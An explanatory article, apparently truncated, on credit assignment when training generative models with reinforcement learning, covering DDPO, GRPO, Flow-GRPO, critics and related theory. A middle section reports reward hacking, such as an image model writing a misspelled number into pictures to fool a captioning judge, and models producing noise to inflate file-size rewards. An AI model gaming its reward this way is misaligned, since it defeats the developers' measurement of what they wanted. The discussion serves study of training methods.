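# Credit assignment across intermediate steps in reinforcement learning of generative models

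## Generation as a sequence of decisions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step of a process contributed to the result. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a scoring rule gives a program's behaviour a number, called a reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now apply these methods to generative models, which write text and make images.

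A generative model builds its output in many small steps, but the reward often comes only when the output is complete, based on whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, for example, or whether people like an image. Whoever runs the training must decide how to assign credit to each step. They can give every step the same score, or train a second network to predict the final score from partial output. They can also regenerate the rest of the output from an intermediate point and score the result, or score each step directly.

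### How the models generate

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, a neural network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a school-level arithmetic answer at about 500 tokens and a hard competition answer at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents, which are language models that call tools and read the results over many turns, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering set-up.

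A diffusion model works on the whole image at once. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real images little by little until nothing of the picture is left, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, write one such step as a draw from a bell curve:

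$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current noisy image, $c$ is the prompt, $\mu_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image, and $\sigma_t$ is the fixed amount of fresh randomness. The index $t$ decreases from $x_T$ (pure noise) to $x_0$ (the finished image). High-quality generation typically takes tens or hundreds of these steps, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

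### States, actions and rewards

Both procedures can be described as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. The generative model is the policy, which gives a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that produces one output.

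| | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image |
| Action | The next token | The next, slightly cleaner image |
| Policy | The network's probabilities over the vocabulary | The bell curve around the network's estimate |
| Next state | The text with the new token appended | The image just drawn, one noise level lower |
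| Reward | Zero until the end, then a score for the finished text | Zero until the end, then a score for the finished image |

Black and colleagues set out the mapping in the right-hand column for their method, DDPO, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used the same mapping in concurrent work, *DPOK*. *GARDO* (2025) applies it to flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and also turn noise into data. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) extends it to flow models for discrete data.

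In both columns, the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Appending a token to a text gives one possible longer text, and sampling an image makes that image the new state. All the randomness after the initial state therefore comes from the policy, which simplifies the mathematics below. With a robot, the same action can lead to different states because its wheels may slip. Agents are the exception among language models, because a web page or a tool may answer the same request differently on different days.

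The mapping leaves some freedom in what counts as a step. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats a whole reasoning step, such as a line of algebra, as one action. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many implementations treat the entire completion as a single action. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text and, at each step, predicts all the masked tokens in parallel but commits to only a few. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) notes that three training methods for such models each assign one number to the whole completion, regardless of when each token became fixed. It hypothesizes that this gives too little weight to decisive steps, such as choosing the operator in a sum, and too much to routine filling-in.

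*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), which proposes an alternative, observes that treating each denoising step as an action multiplies the length of the decision problem, typically by 10 to 50, and so makes credit assignment harder. Treating steps as actions also rules out samplers that add no fresh noise, because each of their steps has only one possible outcome and training has nothing to compare.

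### Return, value and advantage

Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r_t$ for the reward, with $t$ now counting forward from 0 to $T-1$ for both kinds of model. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

Textbook definitions of the return usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Language-model training mostly omits it because the text always ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite, and because the aim is a good completion rather than an early reward. Without discounting, if the only reward is a final reward $R$, the return from every step is $R$.

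The value function is the expected return from a state if the current policy continues from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a half-written proof is the probability that the current model, continuing from it, gets the answer right. Value therefore depends on the model as well as the text. A stronger model may complete a proof that a weaker one would get wrong, and the value of the same partial proof changes as the model is trained.

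Fixing the next action as well gives the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

It measures how much better the chosen step is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Because the next state follows exactly from the action, Lambert can reduce this to a form with no action values in it:

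$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With no reward before the end, the advantage of every step except the last is the change in value. If a model would solve a problem 60 per cent of the time from the current line, and 80 per cent of the time after the next line, that line has an advantage of 0.2. The intermediate values cancel when the advantages are summed over a trajectory, so exact advantages divide $R - V(s_0)$, the final reward minus the reward expected at the start, fully among the steps.

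Zhang's survey defines an action's credit as the outcome with that action minus the outcome with some reference action, starting from the same state. Choosing a different reference action, or a different model to complete the generation, gives a different quantity. The advantage uses the policy's own average choice as the reference and has the current policy complete the generation. A step's credit need not match how plausible the step looks to a reader.

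### The policy gradient

Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected final score, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. The direction to move in is the gradient of $J$. The derivation starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is the probability of the starting state times the probabilities of the actions:

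$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

In general there would also be a factor for each transition, but here those factors equal one. Now $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, and an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, turns the gradient of this sum back into an average over trajectories:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

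The logarithm turns the product into a sum over steps, and the starting state drops out because it does not depend on $\theta$. A program can estimate the right-hand side by generating outputs, scoring them and averaging. It does not need to differentiate the reward, so the reward can be a human rating, a unit test or the size of an image file.

Each term has two factors. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that makes this step more likely, and the number in front of it says how far to go, and in which direction. In the formula above that number is the total reward, the same for every step. It does not have to be. Lambert gives the general form, following earlier work by John Schulman and colleagues:

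$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\Psi_t$ may be the total reward, the return from step $t$, that return minus a baseline, the action value, the advantage, or the one-step difference $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. In each case, $\Psi_t$ estimates the credit for step $t$ and multiplies that step's update. Most credit assignment methods differ in how they compute $\Psi_t$.

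These choices can be swapped without changing the average update because of a short fact about probabilities. For any state $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A baseline is any quantity $b(s_t)$ that depends on the state but not on the chosen action. Subtracting it from the return does not change the expected gradient. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to drop rewards that came before a step, since the step cannot have caused them. When the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop.

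A baseline changes how noisy the update is. Each update averages over a limited number of outputs, and if every score lies between 90 and 100, the raw formula makes all the sampled steps more likely, with only small differences between better and worse ones. Subtracting the average score, about 95, makes the result positive for better-than-average outputs and negative for the rest. The value function is a more refined baseline because it compares each output with the score expected from the same state. Lambert notes that the advantage gives the lowest noise in theory, provided one can compute it accurately. This is difficult because nobody knows the exact values of a large model's half-finished outputs. An error in a baseline that depends only on the state just leaves more noise, but an error in the estimate of $V(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the action, can push the update in the wrong direction.

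For text, the token-by-token view and the single-action view give the same update if every token receives the same score, because the log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In a diffusion model, very many denoising paths can lead to the same image, and the image's total probability has no usable formula, but the probability of each step is given by the bell curve above. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with a single-action method that approximates the image's probability, and found DDPO more effective. Diffusion training thus benefits from treating each step separately, even when all the steps share one final reward.

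### Keeping close to the original model

Reinforcement learning usually begins with a capable model, and pushing hard on a reward can damage what that model already does well. Lambert lists the signs in language models: repeated text, sudden changes of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. Fan and colleagues worry that an image model will fit the reward too closely and lose the skill it started with. The common precaution is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's probabilities away from those of the original. The training then maximises

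$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The cost is high where the new model often produces things that the original would almost never have produced. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use some version of it in 2026, according to Lambert.

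For text the penalty splits by token. Shen and colleagues write it as a step reward of

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

on every token, with the final reward added on the last. A system whose task reward is a single number at the end may therefore already have a dense signal running through it, though one that says only "stay close". Some methods, among them the widely used GRPO, keep the penalty as a separate term in the objective and out of the rewards.

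For images, Fan and colleagues want to penalise only the change in the finished picture, since nobody looks at the intermediate ones. Computing that change requires the same missing formula for an image's total probability. They instead penalise the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which they prove is never smaller than the change in the finished picture. This is stricter than what they wanted, because it also penalises the model for reaching the same images by a different route.

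### Rewards, predictions and process reward models

Rewards, value functions and critics can all assign a number to an intermediate step, and writers on this subject often confuse them. A reward defines the goal. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes it as a way to specify what a system should achieve while leaving open how to achieve it. A value function predicts how much reward is still to come and adds no goal of its own. One can check its prediction by letting the model continue and looking at the result. A critic is a network trained to make this prediction.

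The *Reasoning Language Models* paper illustrates the difference between reward and value with the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. Suppose the solver's next step is to substitute $y = \sqrt{1-x^2}$. If only the final answer earns a reward, the reward for this step is zero, but its value may still be high because the substitution makes a correct answer likely.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model estimates the chance of future success. But a popular way to label training data is to sample several continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. This count measures value, so a PRM trained on it learns to predict success.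 According to the paper, this is a source of error when the purpose is to find mistakes. Lambert defines PRMs more loosely, as any model whose training uses a label for each reasoning step.

A step's correctness and its value, meaning the predicted chance of eventual success, can differ even in ordinary cases. A correct line of algebra has low value if it belongs to an approach that leads nowhere, while a line with a slip can have high value if the model usually repairs the slip two lines later. Training that rewards correct steps therefore has a different objective from training that uses predicted success to divide up a final reward. Scorers of either kind can be called step scorers, and the same network can serve in both roles, so the name does not identify the training objective.

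### Fifty choices

In a toy problem, a generator makes 50 independent choices in a row. At the start of training, each choice is good with probability 1/2. The only reward comes at the end and equals the number of good choices, so an untrained generator scores 25 on average and a perfect one scores 50. The state is the list of choices so far, and the action is the next choice. The policy has a separate probability of choosing well at each step, and training should raise all 50.

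Suppose a run of 50 choices scores 28, against an average of 25 that serves as the baseline. An update based only on the total makes all 50 choices more likely, including the 22 bad ones. These errors average out over many runs because each good choice raises the total. Scoring each choice separately could remove the need for this averaging, and would show the designer where the generator goes wrong.

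In real generation, unlike in the toy problem, an early token can change what all the later ones mean. The toy problem also assumes a reward that counts exactly what the designer wants, whereas step scorers for real models are mostly trained networks, which make mistakes. If the scorer consistently marks the bad option at choice 17 as good, training will push that choice the wrong way in every run, and the measured score will rise while the output gets worse. Raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called exploitation, or reward hacking. Fifty marks leave many more places for such an error than one reliable total does. A finer signal may therefore give developers better control over what a model learns, give the model more to exploit, or both.

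## Starting with one reward for the finished output

The simplest procedure scores each output only when it is complete and applies that score to every step that produced it. It doesn't require training a second network or judging partial outputs, such as a half-written proof. Researchers have built strong image and language models this way, so it is the natural starting point, and any finer method has to improve on it enough to justify the extra work.

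### DDPO for images

DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, works in rounds. Their experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model that makes images from text prompts. One round went as follows:

1. The program generates 256 images in 50 denoising steps each, and keeps all the intermediate images.
2. A reward function scores the 256 finished images.
3. From each score the program subtracts the running mean of scores for the same prompt, then divides by their running standard deviation.
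4. It multiplies the result by the gradient of the log-probability of each of the image's 50 steps, and adds up the products.
5. It moves the network's parameters in the direction of the sum. The next round starts from the changed network.

So 256 scores provide the training signal for 12,800 denoising steps. The third step keeps separate records for each prompt because some prompts are easier than others. With a single mean for all prompts, a mediocre picture of a cat could earn positive credit just because the model draws cats well. Each prompt's mean is the baseline, an estimate of the value of the starting state.

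Write $\hat r$ for the normalised reward and $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ for the probability of one denoising step. The first of DDPO's two gradient estimators is the policy gradient derived earlier, with $\hat r$ as the multiplier $\Psi_t$ at every step. Because each step is a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_\theta$, the gradient that $\hat r$ multiplies has a concrete form:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,(\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta)^{\top}\,(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta)$$

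The difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. If the finished image scores above average, the update shifts the network's mean in the direction of the noise at all 50 steps, including any where the noise made the image worse. If the image scores below average, the update shifts the mean in the opposite direction at every step.

This estimator allows only one parameter change per round, because the formula holds only for images from the current network. The second estimator allows several. It weights each step by the ratio of its probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones, a correction known as importance sampling:

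$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \rho_t\,\hat r(x_0, c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

The correction becomes unreliable when the two networks differ too much. Black and colleagues therefore borrow a device called clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. For each step the program maximises

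$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat r,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat r\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the given range by the nearest end of the range. Once a well-rewarded step has become more probable by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, making it still more probable earns nothing. Black and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, far below the usual values in reinforcement learning, and split the 256 images into four batches with one parameter change each.

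They compared both estimators with reward-weighted regression, the single-action method mentioned earlier. That method repeatedly applies ordinary diffusion training to the model's own images, giving more weight to high-scoring ones. One version used weights proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, and another kept only the images that scored above a threshold. The three tasks were making the image file small, making it large, and scoring well on a predictor of aesthetic quality that other researchers had trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three. The importance-sampling estimator did slightly better than the basic one, probably because it updates the parameters more often.

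Black and colleagues also checked whether DDPO outperformed regression only because it collected fresh images more often, every 256 images rather than every 10,000. Regression improved when they refreshed its data more frequently, up to a point, but never reached DDPO's final level. DDPO's gain came from using exact step probabilities, not from finer credit assignment, since all 50 steps received the same credit.

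### GRPO for text

For text, the most common version of this procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In place of a running record for each prompt, GRPO generates a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ receives the reward $R_i$, every token $t$ in it receives the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

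Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a correct answer receives +1.73 and each token of a wrong one receives −0.58. If only one answer is correct, each of its tokens receives +3.87 and each token of the other answers receives −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight.

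The group mean is not strictly a baseline, because a baseline must not depend on the chosen step and the group mean includes the answer's own reward. This is harmless because, before the division, it multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction.

GRPO clips each token's contribution just as DDPO clips each denoising step's. Write $L_{i,t}$ for the clipped quantity at token $t$ of answer $i$, with the advantage $\hat A_{i,t}$ in place of $\hat r$, and $\ell_i$ for the number of tokens in the answer. GRPO then maximises the average of these quantities minus a KL penalty:

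$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\ell_i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Because of the factor $1/\ell_i$, a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant, DAPO, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole group and so gives all tokens equal weight.

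The original experiments trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers per question and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. After training, it solved 88.2 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 51.7 per cent of those in MATH, a set of competition problems. These scores were higher than those of any open model of up to 70 billion parameters at the time.

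### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

GRPO requires a probability for each step, but the usual samplers for flow models don't provide one because they add no fresh noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding randomness to the sampler.

Let $t$ now run continuously from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). The network predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, and the ordinary sampler computes $x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + v_\theta\,\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is negative. The random version is

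$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a bell curve. The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise still mixed into the image. The new sampler removes a little more of this old noise and adds the same amount of fresh noise. In the limit of small steps, images at each noise level keep the distribution they had under the original sampler. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve, as in a diffusion model, and GRPO applies unchanged. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, the advantage then has the same value at every denoising step.

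When very little fresh noise is added, the images in a group hardly differ and the reward rises slowly. Adding far too much degrades the images so badly that all rewards are zero and training fails. Liu and colleagues also found that they could train on cruder images, made with 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 kept for final use. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

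"Flow-GRPO: Training Flow Matching Models via Online RL" trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether an image shows the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Accuracy rose from 63 to 95 per cent. In a separate task, the accuracy of text in images rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Training on prompts for two, three or four objects also raised the model's success rate on prompts for five or six, from 13 to 48 per cent.

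*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) independently applied GRPO to diffusion models, flow models and video generation, again with the same reward at every step. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, training against a predictor of human preferences raised the predictor's score from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO reached 0.297. Both methods use one reward for all steps, so finer credit assignment does not explain this gap either.

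According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), researchers have since extended the approach to speech, three-dimensional objects and robot control. The generic recipe in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still computes one advantage per output. Stepwise alternatives include those in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) and *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026). In the latter, Tong, Liu and colleagues found that giving every step the same advantage reinforced some denoising steps that had lowered the expected score.

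### The noise in a shared reward

The toy problem with 50 choices shows how much such mistakes matter. Each choice $k$ has its own parameter $\theta_k$, and the probability of choosing well is $1/(1+e^{-\theta_k})$. All parameters start at 0, so all probabilities start at 1/2. At that point, the derivative $z_k$ of the log-probability with respect to $\theta_k$ is $+1/2$ for a good choice and $-1/2$ for a bad one.

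The total reward minus its mean, $R - 25$, equals the sum of all 50 values $z_j$. The gradient estimate for choice $k$ from one run is therefore

$$g_k = z_k\,(R - 25) = z_k^2 + z_k\sum_{j \neq k} z_j = \frac{1}{4} + z_k\sum_{j \neq k} z_j$$

The 1/4 is the signal: it is always positive, and it makes the good option more likely. The second term comes from the other 49 choices. It averages zero, because they are independent of choice $k$, but it adds noise. Each $z_j$ has a variance of 1/4, so the sum has a variance of 49/4, and multiplying by $z_k$ gives

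$$\text{Var}(g_k) = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{49}{4} = \frac{49}{16}$$

The standard deviation is 7/4, seven times the signal. Averaging over $n$ runs gives a standard error of $7/(4\sqrt{n})$, which equals the signal at 49 runs. The update for a given choice then still has the wrong sign about one time in six. With 196 runs, the signal is twice the standard error, and the sign is wrong about one time in forty. If each choice had its own correct score, a single run would give exactly 1/4 for every choice.

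Training needs 49 runs in total rather than 49 per choice, because the same runs are used for all 50 choices. For $T$ choices it needs $T-1$ runs, so the number grows linearly with the length of the output. Multiplying the reward by a constant does not reduce the number of runs, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

By this formula, a 10-step image needs 9 runs and a 500-token answer needs 499. Zhang reports an average of about 23,000 tokens for the model DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems from 2025, and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for agents. Training works even though nobody generates 23,000 answers to each question. One reason is that a real model gives most tokens a probability close to 1, where the gradient of the log-probability is close to zero, so those tokens add little noise. Another is that all the tokens share one set of parameters, so updates from different positions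 and questions add up. The toy problem shows how the number of samples grows with length, but not how many a real model needs.

Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. It works less well for agents, where dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as one wrong tool call at turn 3.

### How models exploit a final reward

A model can exploit even a single score per output. Black and colleagues documented two cases. In the first, the reward was the size of the compressed image file. The model learned to add sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which compress badly, and eventually produced only noise. The reward measured file size accurately, but a large file was not what anyone wanted from an image generator.

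In the second case, the error came from the model that judged the images. This model, LLaVA, described each picture in words, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt, which asked for a certain number of animals. The trained model learned to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA took the count from the writing, so the image received a reward for six turtles.

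On their project page, Black and colleagues report that the model eventually destroyed all meaningful content with every objective. They used no KL penalty, and they chose by hand the last version of the model before it deteriorated to produce their examples.

Xue and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. Training the image model FLUX only on the preference predictor made its pictures look unnatural and "oily" and lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a second reward for agreement between image and prompt raised the score to 0.687.

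The evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it and left it out. Liu and colleagues found the same GenEval accuracy of 95 per cent with and without it, but very different images. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality that was not part of the reward, the original model scored 4.07, the model trained with the penalty 4.01, and the one trained without it 2.77. When the reward was a preference predictor, quality held up without the penalty, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. A developer who watches only the training reward will miss these losses of quality and variety. However, training with the penalty takes longer to reach the same reward.

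### How much information a final reward contains

The noise in one estimator does not settle how much a learner could in principle extract from final rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this for a fixed collection of $N$ trajectories, each with only its total reward $R$. Their method looks through a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rules for scoring steps and picks the one whose step rewards best add up to the known totals:

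$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

It then passes these estimated step rewards to any training method that requires them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected reward according to the estimate. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

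$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The set $\mathcal{R}$ must contain the true rule, and total rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ compares the policy $\pi$ with the policy that produced the data. For each state and action, take the probability that $\pi$ reaches that state and takes that action, and divide it by the same probability under the old policy. $C(\pi)$ is the largest of these ratios. If it is moderate, enough data with final rewards can do the work of data with step rewards.

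This is surprising because a wrong rule might give too much credit early in a trajectory and too little later, and still match every total. The proof relies on the fact that many different beginnings can lead to the same state, and many different continuations can follow it. For the totals to match, every continuation would have to cancel the error from every beginning. This is possible only if the error is nearly the same for all beginnings, in which case it does little harm.

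This argument does not apply well to language models. The state of a text generator is the whole text so far, so each state can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues note, in their discussion of preference training, that at the token level the coverage coefficient essentially becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole trajectories. Such ratios can grow exponentially with length. If a new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 per cent higher than the old model did, the ratio for the whole text is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Diffusion models do not have this problem, by contrast, because a noisy image does not contain the steps that led to it.

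The bound also allows the number of trajectories to grow with the cube of $H$, which is already 125,000 for 50 steps, so a problem that is "no harder up to polynomial factors" may still need far more trajectories in practice. The theorem assumes that the step rewards add up to the total, so it doesn't cover feedback such as a teacher marking a wrong line in a solution with the right answer, which gives information that the total doesn't contain.

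In a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the learner collect its own data. They found an efficient method for problems where one fixed mixture of data can cover all the policies under consideration. But they constructed another problem where learning from final rewards takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards, with the number of features on which the reward depends as the exponent. That problem has only two steps, so a short trajectory alone does not make final rewards sufficient.

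*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the success of methods like GRPO. A language model computes each token from its internal representations of the earlier ones. During the update, gradients flow back through these connections, so an early representation changes according to its effect on later tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues prove that, in an idealised continuous version of the model, this signal equals the gradient of the value function on average. Real models draw discrete tokens, and the gradient cannot pass through the draw. The bound on the resulting error is small only when the model is nearly certain of its next token, so it is weakest where the model is undecided, which is where credit for choosing one token over another matters most.

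### DeepSeek-R1 and process rewards

The best-known practical case for final rewards is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with GRPO, directly from a base model without worked examples. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its reasoning grew longer.

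The accompanying report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels do not scale. Third, using a trained step scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining the scorer complicates the whole process. The company still found such models useful for choosing the best of several answers and for guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

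The report gives no measurements for this failed attempt by one capable team, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. By contrast, *DeepSeekMath*, published by the same company a year earlier, found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on two benchmarks when GRPO rewarded each reasoning step than when it rewarded only the final output. That experiment was much smaller, so the model had less time and capacity to find flaws in the scorer. The two results are compatible if step rewards help at first but hurt as training continues.

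### When no attempt succeeds

Developers can easily mistake another problem for poor credit assignment. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. With a success rate $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^G$:

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no success | Groups of 64 with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
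| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answers and are wasted. Groups in which every answer is correct are also wasted. The DAPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, which removes the empty updates but does not produce any additional correct answers.

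If every output in a group fails, dividing the final reward differently among the steps cannot help, because there is no reward to divide. A critic trained only on failures predicts failure everywhere, so it gives good and bad steps the same value. If groups contain both successes and failures but learning is slow, poor credit assignment becomes a plausible cause, and more samples or a finer signal may help. Counting these mixed groups is therefore an easy first test before building a step scorer.

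When no output succeeds, developers can generate larger groups, choose easier questions or give partial credit. Liu and colleagues rewarded object counting with $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the requested number and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number in the image. An image with three giraffes instead of four still earned 0.75, so rewards within a group could differ usefully before any image was right. Success on related prompts can also help. Before training, Stable Diffusion never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and it would probably never have improved if trained on that prompt alone. Black and colleagues trained it on other animals and activities at the same time, and its dolphin images improved too.

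Evidence from *DeepSeekMath* suggests that training on final rewards mostly makes a model better at what it can already sometimes do. After training, the most common answer among several attempts was right more often, but the share of problems with at least one right answer did not rise.

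## Training a critic to predict the final reward

When all steps share one reward, most of the noise in a step's update comes from the other steps. A critic can remove some of that noise by predicting the final reward from an unfinished output. The update then uses the difference between the actual reward and the prediction, or between the predictions before and after the step. Researchers call this actor-critic learning, where the policy is the actor.

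### From pole balancing to translation

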